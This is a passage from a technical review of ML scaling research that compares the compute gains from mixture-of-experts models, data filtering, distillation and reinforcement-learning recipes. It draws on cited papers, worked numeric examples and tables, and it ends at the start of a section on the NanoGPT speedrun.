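Mixture: 0.40/n^0.3 + 0.42/t^0.3

The mixture makes better use of its size but needs slightly more data. With t fixed at 1, its lead in loss is 0.10/n^0.3 − 0.02. As n grows, the benefit of the experts shrinks while the data penalty stays at 0.02, so the lead reaches zero at about 214 billion parameters. If the data grows with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter, the penalty shrinks too and the lead is 0.08/n^0.3, which never reaches zero.

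| Active parameters | Lead in loss, 20 billion tokens | Gain, 20 billion tokens | Lead in loss, 20 tokens per parameter | Gain, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.080 | 1.8x | 0.080 | 1.9x |
| 10 billion | 0.030 | 1.5x | 0.040 | 1.9x |
| 100 billion | 0.005 | 1.1x | 0.020 | 1.9x |
| 1 trillion | −0.007 | 0.7x | 0.010 | 1.9x |

Clark and colleagues' formula can also predict that a mixture's lead will end when it won't. Without the extra data penalty in the example (0.40 instead of 0.42), the mixture would stay ahead at every size, but its lead with fixed data would still shrink. The formula would represent the shrinking lead with a positive c, and any positive c produces a cutoff at some finite size. The formula also has no term for the amount of data, unlike the other four earlier scaling laws compared in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*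 (2025).

At the predicted cutoff of 937 billion parameters, 130 billion tokens would be only 0.14 tokens per active parameter, far fewer than any developer would use. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20. Clark and colleagues fitted their prediction to models trained on between 100 and about 8,700 tokens per active parameter, so it extends far beyond the conditions they tested.

Their extra runs suggest that mixture-of-experts models benefit more from longer training. Quadrupling the training tokens lowered the loss of the 15-million-parameter model by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts.

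However, Krajewski and colleagues' fitted formulas don't support their explanation. In these formulas, the mixture's data term is smaller than the dense model's for any run longer than about 1,300 tokens. At 130 billion tokens, the formulas predict that the mixture does better at every model size, so they don't reproduce the cutoff. The experiments also didn't test models with too little data, since every mixture had more than 300 tokens per active parameter. A fixed training length is a good reason to distrust the predicted cutoff, but these runs don't show that a dense model would do better at that point.

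The two studies also differed in their routers, datasets and expert sizes, and Clark and colleagues put experts in only every other layer.

### How large the gain is and whether it grows

The 20x gain is probably too high because Krajewski and colleagues used the same peak learning rate, 0.0002, for every model. At 25 million active parameters, a formula in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) puts the best learning rate at about 0.0045 for a dense model and 0.0016 for a mixture with 64 experts. The two papers used different data and batch sizes, but 0.0002 would be much further from the best rate for the dense baseline than for the mixture.

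The 2024 study's evidence that the gain grows with scale is also weak. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, so even the gain at 10^20 is an extrapolation. The fitted exponent for how loss falls with compute is 0.0645 for mixtures and 0.0632 for dense models, assuming the best split between model size and data and leaving granularity aside. When Krajewski and colleagues refitted the mixture formula without the best fifth of the runs, its exponent fell to 0.0628, which would make the gain over the original dense fit shrink with scale.

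Ludziejewski and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran more than 280 experiments with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, adjusted the learning rate to model size and number of experts, and let it decay to zero. Their formula allows the benefit of experts to shrink with model size and grow with data. When model size and training length were optimal for each budget, mixtures saved more compute as the budget grew. At 10^20 FLOPs, the best allocation was 1.7 billion parameters and 9.7 billion tokens for a dense model, but 0.67 billion active parameters and 24.9 billion tokens for a mixture with 32 experts. Training both on 9.7 billion tokens would therefore put the mixture at a disadvantage.

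Tian and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain directly, under the name efficiency leverage. They trained more than 300 models and predicted good learning rates and batch sizes for each budget, separately for dense models and mixtures. For a fixed share of active experts, the gain rose with compute. For a mixture that activates 3.1% of its experts, with a granularity of 12 by their definition, the fitted formula gives about 2.9x at 10^18 FLOPs, 4.6x at 10^20 and 7.2x at 10^22. (These figures take logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity, which reproduces their published estimate of just over 7x.)

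They tested the prediction by training Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about 7.2 times as much compute, while Ling-mini-beta stored nearly three times as many parameters. Their final losses differed by 0.01 or less. If Ling-mini-beta's loss was 0.01 higher, the gain would fall from 7.2x to about 6.2x, based on the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. That is still above the 5x that the formula gives at the largest budgets used to fit it, so the test supports a growing gain, though with only one pair of models.

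Ling-mini-beta, the mixture-of-experts model, scored slightly higher than the dense model on average across the benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0), but much lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also found that models with a smaller share of active parameters did worse on some tasks than their pretraining loss suggested. That shortfall was mainly in reading comprehension, where Ling-mini-beta did better than the dense model, so the pattern isn't consistent. A gain measured by loss may still overstate the benefit for some uses.

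Abnar and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of using fewer active parameters fades at larger budgets, as long as the total number of parameters can grow. The reduction in loss was about the same at each budget they tested, which means the efficiency gain grows with budget. By contrast, the theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents, so the gain would stay roughly constant.

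### When memory is limited too

The advantage of mixtures may really end when memory is fixed. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their formula to find the best number of experts for a model that must run within a given amount of memory. With 80 gigabytes, the capacity of one large graphics processor, the best number was at least 32 at 10^21 FLOPs, 16 at 10^22 and 8 at 10^23, but 1 (a dense model) at 10^24. With 640 gigabytes, 16 experts were still best at 10^24.

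A mixture limited to the same total size as a dense model uses fewer parameters per token, so the same compute can train it on more tokens. That helps when training is short. As the budget grows, extra tokens help less, and using every parameter on every token becomes more valuable. Abnar and colleagues likewise found that, for a fixed total number of parameters, the best share of active experts rose with the compute budget.

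*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared mixtures with dense models that had the same total number of parameters and the same training compute. At 2 billion parameters, mixtures outperformed dense models when about 15% to 48% of their parameters were active, and 20% was best. The best mixture's validation error fell between those of two dense models, one trained with the same compute and one with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between them gives a compute gain of about 1.4x, far below the gains measured without a limit on memory.

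That mixture needed 4.6 times as much data as the dense model. To equalize data as well, Li and colleagues repeated a smaller dataset in tests at 3 and 7 billion parameters. The mixtures still had a lower validation error than the dense models. After fine-tuning, however, the 7-billion-parameter mixture pretrained on repeated data scored 24.6% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 32.9% when it had been pretrained on fresh data.

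The best active share was also about 20% at 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues say this contradicts Abnar and colleagues, who found that the best share falls as model size grows. But the larger models also had about three times as much compute, which should bring the best share back up, according to the earlier findings. The experiment covers too few model sizes and budgets to show whether the 1.4x gain would last.

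| Comparison | Equal | Not equal | Gain or advantage as the budget grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Compute, data | Memory | Shrinks, with a predicted end |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Data, memory | 20x, rising to over 40x by extrapolation |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, no memory limit | Compute | Data, memory | Rises |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, memory limit | Compute, memory limit | Data | Predicted to end |
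| Abnar and colleagues, free model size | Compute | Data, memory | No decline |
| Tian and colleagues, fitted formula | Loss | Compute, data, memory | 2.9x to 7.2x |
| Tian and colleagues, Ling-mini-beta | Data, approximate loss | Compute, memory | 6x to 7x at one budget |
| Li and colleagues, fresh data | Compute, total parameters | Data | About 1.4x at one budget |
| Li and colleagues, repeated data | Compute, total parameters, distinct data | Tokens processed | Still ahead, but not tested for a trend |

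All of these gains are measured in arithmetic operations, not time. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also finds that mixtures with a smaller active share reach a lower loss at every compute budget, but as its title indicates, the design that makes the best use of compute may not be the best one for a real cluster. Mixtures often use hardware less efficiently because they move tokens between experts and split large calculations into smaller ones. Li and colleagues included the dense model with extra compute partly for this reason.

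## Filtered data and distillation

Data filters and distillation save compute by giving the model more to learn from each example, but experiments have found training budgets at which each method's advantage ends. A filter removes low-quality data before training, so less data remains and a long run has to repeat it. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, whose quality limits how much the small model can gain. Filtering raw web text, however, may remain useful at budgets far beyond any current training run.

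### Why a strict filter loses value in long runs

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) tested filters on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs from the web. One widely used filter, developed for the LAION image datasets, keeps only pairs that an existing CLIP model rates as a good match, about 10% of this pool. Filtering happens once, before training, so it avoids the extra work per step that made RHO loss slow. The researchers trained models of one size on the filtered and unfiltered data, counted the budget in pairs processed (including repeats), and measured average accuracy on 18 tasks.

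With a budget of 128 million pairs, accuracy was 7.5% higher with the filter. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered data gave better results. At that point, the filtered run had gone through its 12.8 million pairs about 35 times, while the unfiltered run had gone through the full pool three or four times.

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a scaling law in which repeated data loses value. The error after n examples is

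y = a·n^b + d

where a is a constant and d is the irreducible error. The exponent b is negative, and a more negative b means more useful data. In the k-th pass through the same data, the exponent shrinks to

b_k = b·(1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

so the data loses half its value every τ passes. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After about four passes, another pass through the best tenth was worth less than a first pass through the fourth-best.

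They used the values for each tenth to predict how well combinations of tenths would work, without training on those combinations. For accuracy on ImageNet, the predicted best choice was the top 10% of the data for budgets up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% above that. Actual training runs matched the predictions at both ends of the range, with the top 10% doing best at 32 million pairs and the top 30% at 640 million.

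An invented example with two data pools of equal size shows how the gain declines. The first pass through pool A adds 1 point, and the first pass through pool B adds half a point. Each later pass through a pool adds 80% as much as the previous pass through that pool. A strict filter keeps only pool A, while a looser filter keeps both, with the training budget split equally between them.

| Budget, in passes through one pool | Points with A only | Points with A and B | Compute-equivalent gain of the strict filter |
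|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.25x |
| 4 | 2.95 | 2.70 | 1.13x |
| 8 | 4.16 | 4.43 | 0.91x |
| 16 | 4.86 | 6.24 | 0.59x |

The strict filter loses its lead at a budget of just over 6 passes. The best plan would add B even earlier, because a fifth pass through A adds only 0.41 points. If both pools were twice as large, every budget in the table would double. A crossover budget measured on one pool therefore doesn't apply unchanged to a larger one.

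A larger pool may delay the crossover for CLIP even more than the example suggests. CLIP models learn by comparing each image with the captions of other pairs, so doubling the pairs quadruples the comparisons. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether their fitted values hold for a pool 100 times as large.

### How strict a filter should be for language models

An earlier study by Muennighoff and colleagues also found that training language models on the same text about four times was nearly as good as using fresh text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared repeating strictly filtered text with using more text of lower quality. The larger set was RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages cleaned with fairly simple rules, and the stricter set was DCLM-Baseline, the 10% of RefinedWeb that a classifier rates highest. Ten passes through the stricter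 set beat one pass through the larger one at several compute budgets. In the largest test, they trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs.

This result depended on raising the weight decay, which makes it harder for a model to memorize repeated text. On the largest model, ten passes gave an average score of 0.489 on 22 tasks with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. Fresh text of the same quality gave 0.550. A team that kept the usual setting could have mistaken poor tuning for the end of the filter's advantage. But ten passes is well short of the 35 at which the LAION filter fell behind. Fang and colleagues expect a few passes through RefinedWeb to beat many passes through DCLM-Baseline when there is much more compute than data.

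Repetition isn't the only reason to loosen a filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a collection called Nemotron-CC, without repeating any text. The best share to keep rose with training compute C, roughly as

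share in percent = 4 × 10^(−5)·C^0.25.

Keeping 3% of the text was best at 10^20 FLOPs, 10% at around 10^22 and 30% at 10^23. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the runs used for the fit stopped at 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The best share rose much more slowly when the model stayed the same size and was only trained for longer, which suggests that larger models can make better use of low-quality text.

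The size of a filter's gain also depends on the benchmarks used to measure it. Keeping the top 10% of the data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 4.7x over no filtering on the ten benchmarks that the filter targeted, with individual gains ranging from 1.8x to 10.4x. In a longer run on another web collection, a model trained on data chosen by the same filter scored 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. Some of the 4.7x gain therefore comes from matching the data to the targeted benchmarks.

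### Training on the unfiltered web

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether language models need filtering at all. They drew random samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and the source of most of the collections above. On a sample of 670 million tokens, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Each result came from a separate run with its own learning-rate decay, and they tuned the weight decay, so the outcome is unlikely to be explained by an unfinished learning-rate schedule or by using the usual weight decay.

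Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on unfiltered text than on the output of any of the five filters, even though the researchers measured loss on fairly clean English text. A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better when trained on unfiltered text than on the output of the four looser filters.

Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text a model can handle by adding web documents with their words in random order. This made the smallest model worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them, except at the highest ratio, eight to one over normal text, where training stopped too early to tell. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to process bad text separately from good text and still learn something from it, such as which words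 tend to occur together, while a small model does not.

The training budget at which unfiltered text becomes better than filtered text rises quickly with the amount of text available. For models with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb's filter after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes.

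For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossover near 10^30 FLOPs, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. One of their two methods assumes 600 training tokens per parameter. At 10^30 FLOPs, that would mean a model with about 17 trillion parameters and roughly 40 passes through the archive. The prediction is very uncertain because the archive is 24,000 times as large as their largest sample and contains a larger share of duplicate pages than a small random sample does.

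The formula for Nemotron-CC predicts that the best share of the data to keep reaches 100% at a much smaller training budget, about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs. That is also a long extrapolation, and the paper notes that a different curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. But Nemotron-CC had already been partly cleaned, so keeping all of it is much less drastic than training on raw web pages. As budgets grow, a developer might reasonably drop the last, strictest filter long before the first.

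More high-quality text would delay the crossover, and some of it could be synthetic. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes adding selected synthetic documents to DCLM-Baseline when a long run would otherwise repeat the same text. Mohri and colleagues expect synthetic text to raise the budget at which unfiltered data works better, if low-quality pages help because they contain useful information. If those pages help mainly by preventing memorization, synthetic text might be a better choice at any budget.

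### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, the only target is the token that actually comes next, such as "tea" after "she poured a cup of". In distillation, a trained model called the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 50% for "coffee" and 40% for "tea". A second model, the student, learns to match those probabilities, so it gets more information from each token of text.

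Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The best learning rate for ordinary training was also the best for distillation, so a poor learning rate for one method is unlikely to explain the results. They fitted one scaling law to ordinary training and another to distillation. In the distillation law, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a term for how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

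The fitted laws show how the advantage changes for a student with 1 billion parameters. The teacher in this example has a loss of 2.00, about what the law for ordinary training predicts for a model with 7.75 billion parameters trained on 155 billion tokens. The last column counts only the compute used to train the student.

| Student's training tokens | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with distillation | Compute-equivalent gain |
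|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 | 2.9x |
| 512 billion | 2.16 | 2.15 | 1.4x |
| Unlimited | 2.08 | 2.09 | none |

By these formulas, ordinary training reaches a lower loss beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. The exact crossover point is uncertain because the formulas have errors of up to about 1%, or 0.02 in loss, which is more than the gap at 512 billion tokens.

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training eventually catches up with distillation, even if the student has the best possible teacher. With any other teacher, the student levels off at a higher loss than ordinary training would reach. The student's size limits how low its loss can go, and distillation doesn't change that limit but mainly gets the student close to it sooner.

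The crossover comes at a larger budget for larger students because they take longer to approach their limit, but they also need better teachers. In one set of experiments, a student with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher than with ordinary training, while a student with 1.82 billion parameters did so only with teachers trained on 10^21 FLOPs, the largest teacher budget in that set.

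### Who pays for the teacher

Distillation also takes compute to train the teacher and to run it on all of the student's training text. Whether distillation saves compute depends on which of these two uses are counted. The next table includes them for the 1-billion-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens. Ordinary training would take about 58 billion tokens, or 3.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, to reach the same loss. The figures assume that running a model on a token takes a third as much compute as training it on that token.

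| Costs counted | Compute for distillation (FLOPs) | Gain over ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.9x |
| Training the student, running a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher | 4.3 × 10^20 | 0.8x |
| Training the student, running a 3-billion-parameter teacher with the same loss | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.5x |
| Training the student, running and training the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher | 7.6 × 10^21 | 0.05x |

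The smaller teacher would have to train on about 1 trillion tokens to match the larger one. This is why Busbridge and colleagues recommend small teachers with very long training when a teacher already exists and only the compute for running it counts. If the budget also covers the teacher's training, they found that ordinary training is better than distillation for a single student, whatever the teacher, until the two methods converge at very large budgets.

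A developer can spread the compute used to train and run the teacher over several students. In this example, it would take more than 30 students of the same size to save as much compute as training the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher and running it once would use. The developer would also have to store the teacher's outputs, at about 129 kilobytes per token. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens gave almost the same result when the student also learned from the actual next token. A company that needs a large model anyway, for example to offer to customers, can leave the teacher's training out of the compute it counts for distillation.

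Busbridge and colleagues also report that distillation reached a set loss with about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training for a 500-million-parameter student, and about half for a 10-billion-parameter student. They describe these figures as including all of the teacher's compute, but that contradicts their finding that ordinary training takes less compute than distillation when all of the teacher's compute is counted. The figures probably leave out at least the compute used to train the teacher.

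### What could prolong the advantage of distillation

A better teacher delays the crossover, but only up to a point. After that, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which is known as the capacity gap. This is probably because a strong teacher has learned patterns that the student is too small or too briefly trained to reproduce. Larger students, and students with more training, can benefit from stronger teachers.

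Training could avoid the crossover by starting with distillation, while the student still learns faster that way, and then switching to ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

Busbridge and colleagues' results may also not apply when data is scarce. An earlier study of image models by Beyer and colleagues found that distillation worked best with very long training on heavily repeated data. Busbridge and colleagues repeated little data and aren't sure why their results differ. They also didn't test the common practice of training a student on text the teacher wrote. This practice is both distillation and a source of synthetic data, so it could affect both crossovers.

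## Reinforcement learning recipes for language models

After pretraining, developers usually train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the optimizer makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Recipes differ in how fast the model improves and in the level at which it stops improving. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes and found that some recipes that lead at small budgets level off below others. Later studies mostly support this, but they also show that the early part of a run can be a poor predictor of where it will level off.

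### Why performance has a ceiling

Many recipes are variants of GRPO. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a math problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a value of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The optimizer then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for the others. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

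Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct, with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held out of training. A pass rate can't exceed 1, and it usually levels off well below that because some problems stay out of the model's reach. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute in GPU-hours and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint, C_mid, is the budget at which the model has made half of its total gain. The steepness, B, determines how quickly it improves around the midpoint.

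As with loss curves, if two recipes' curves differ only in their midpoints, the compute-equivalent gain of one over the other is constant, while a recipe with a steeper curve has a gain that grows with compute. If the ceilings differ, the ranking can reverse as compute increases, as an invented example shows.

A fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while a slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. Both start at 0.30 and have a steepness of 2.

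| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe | Compute-equivalent gain of the slow recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.425 | 0.321 | 0.30x |
| 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.370 | 0.31x |
| 4,000 | 0.535 | 0.475 | 0.38x |
| 8,000 | 0.546 | 0.580 | undefined |
| 16,000 | 0.549 | 0.629 | undefined |

A team that stopped at 4,000 hours would choose the fast recipe and estimate that the slow one wastes more than 60% of its compute. The curves cross at about 6,000 hours. Beyond about 6,300, the fast recipe can't match the slow one with any amount of compute. Loss curves can also cross in pretraining, often because the learning-rate decay is unfinished. Khatri and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so that can't explain the crossing here.

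### What raised the ceiling and what only saved time

Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe close to GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and changed one part at a time. Most of these runs took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and some ran longer where training stayed stable.

Numerical precision made a large difference. The machines that generate the answers and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

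The loss function also affected the ceiling, which was much higher for CISPO and GSPO than for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The answers used in training come from a slightly older version of the model, so DAPO and CISPO weight each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. DAPO ignores a token once this ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, whereas CISPO only caps the weight, so the token still contributes. DAPO's ceiling also changed with the cutoff for the ratio, so a low ceiling can result from poor tuning rather than a fundamental limit.

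They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all about the same, within an error margin of 0.02, even without the higher precision or with DAPO's loss. The precision fix therefore didn't raise the ceiling by 0.09 in general. It did so in a recipe that was fragile in other ways. (On a larger model, it still helped ScaleRL.)

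Most of the remaining differences were in speed. With a common ceiling, the fitted steepness was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the variant with DAPO's loss. By the formula, ScaleRL's gain over that variant would grow by a factor of about 1.4 with each tenfold increase in compute, though Khatri and colleagues say the error in the steepness is hard to estimate. They also class the methods of loss averaging, reward scaling and problem selection as mainly affecting speed, although some of these had raised the ceiling in the shorter experiments. In the main text, they describe the benefit of PipelineRL, which immediately sends each update to the machines that write answers, mostly as speed, but in an appendix they say that it also affects the ceiling.

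Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model raised the ceiling even with ScaleRL:

| Setting | Ceiling | Steepness | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, batch size 768, answers up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Training length limit of 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

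The larger batch and the longer answers are real cases of the crossing in the example. If the starting pass rate was between 0.2 and 0.4, their fitted curves cross the standard setting's curve somewhere between 28,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Someone comparing final scores after 16,000 GPU-hours would have rejected both changes.

### How far to trust a fitted ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which used the larger batch, and used it to predict the rest. The pass rate followed the prediction closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of the Scout run also predicted its pass rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

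The large budgets make these successes look more impressive than they are. With the fitted midpoint and steepness, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. If it started from a pass rate of 0.3, the second 50,000 hours added less than 0.02, so a forecast of no further improvement would have been almost as accurate.

The S-curve did much better than the power law that researchers normally use for pretraining. A power law fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered that to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 both times. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports similar stability: removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. That paper still treats fitted curves as an addition to long runs, not a substitute.

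Before the midpoint, though, even the right formula can't identify the ceiling. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the curve is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives almost the same values. The slow recipe in the example has a ceiling of 0.65. A recipe with a ceiling of 1.0 and a midpoint of 5,657 hours would have a pass rate of 0.378 after 2,000 hours, compared with 0.370 for the slow recipe. Noise could easily hide that difference.

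Khatri and colleagues' short experiments are vulnerable to this problem. The researchers tested the model every 100 steps and usually ignored the first 1,500 hours, which leaves only about 17 measurements in a 4,000-hour run. The starting recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 hours, so it might never have reached its fitted ceiling.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a 14-billion-parameter model, which they trained once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted each run up to step 200 with both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a ceiling as the S-curve predicted. They could not have told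 from the early fits which pattern to expect. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but much less so for coding and planning.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies small language models trained to play chess and then trained with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs didn't get far enough to show a ceiling, so the researchers fitted straight lines to most of the results. Only the runs of a 20-million-parameter model had enough data to determine an S-curve. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise describes its reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 as designed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". A pass rate must eventually level off, but it may do so only beyond the budget that a developer can afford.

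The assumed curve shape affects the estimated ceiling even when the bend is visible. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses a curve that approaches its ceiling exponentially, much faster than the S-curve does. Such a curve will tend to give a lower ceiling when fitted to a run that is still rising slowly. *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) also reports exponential levelling-off, in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and recommends using the fit to decide when to stop training. That may save compute for a fixed recipe, but it is risky for choosing between recipes, because a slow recipe with a high ceiling needs a longer run to show its advantage.

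### When a plateau ends

The ceiling in the formula applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, and changing any of them can restart progress. *RLVE* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose performance had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 GPU-hours on a new collection of training environments raised it by 3.37 points. The plateau was therefore largely due to the training problems.

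Changing the method can also restart improvement after a plateau. *BroRL* (2025) reports that a model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps improved again when it wrote 512 answers per problem instead of 16. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), switching to a form of self-distillation after a plateau took an 8-billion-parameter model to 66.8% accuracy, 4.9 points above continued standard training. These are peak scores, which aren't evidence that the model can sustain higher accuracy. A rival method in the same test reached 64.1% and then declined quickly.

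In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the number of answers per problem more systematically, using about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models. With 32 problems per batch, runs with few answers per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, and runs with more answers overtook them at larger budgets. On fairly easy problems, 512 answers eventually did best, and 2,048 did no better. On hard problems, the best number was lower because many of the extra answers went to problems that the model never solved.

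This seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues, who found little difference between 8 and 32 answers per problem. But they kept the total batch size constant, so more answers meant fewer problems per batch. In the main experiments of Cheng, Xie and colleagues, the batch grew with the number of answers, so their result is partly another case of large batches outperforming small ones late in training. However, more answers per problem were still better in longer runs with a fixed batch of easy problems. When they trained on 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number of answers per problem was 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

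### Other models, tasks and measures

Larger models usually get more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. The larger Scout model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same advantage across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, though the improvement in learning efficiency tended to level off as models grew.

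Better pretraining also improves the results of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that chess models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more data also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. These models differed in size or in the amount of pretraining data, not in optimizer, so the result doesn't establish that lowering the loss with a better optimizer would help as much.

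Recipe rankings may not carry over between model sizes. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares several methods, including DPO, a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reports rankings that reverse with scale. Some apparent gains may also be noise. In the same paper, a DPO variant called ORPO scored 4.1 points above plain DPO over five runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of variants tested.

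Whether a training run's performance is predictable can depend on how it is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents and extrapolated their performance over up to a hundredfold increase in compute. This worked when they rated agents by how often one outscored another, but not when they used the average game score. In one game, the usual trend in the best model size also reversed over a range of budgets, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

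Cheng, Huang and colleagues let language models try each problem up to 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning most often improved the score with one attempt but lowered the score with 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A recipe can therefore raise the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues measured while reducing the range of problems the model can solve with many attempts.

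## The GPT-2 speedrun and other searches on small models

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a set loss as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Since May 2024, entrants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to less than 80 seconds. Some of their changes also speed up the training of models several times larger, as does a set of changes that an AI agent found on a small model. However, only part of these gains has been tested on larger models, and some changes probably help only at the size they were tuned for.

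### Rules and records

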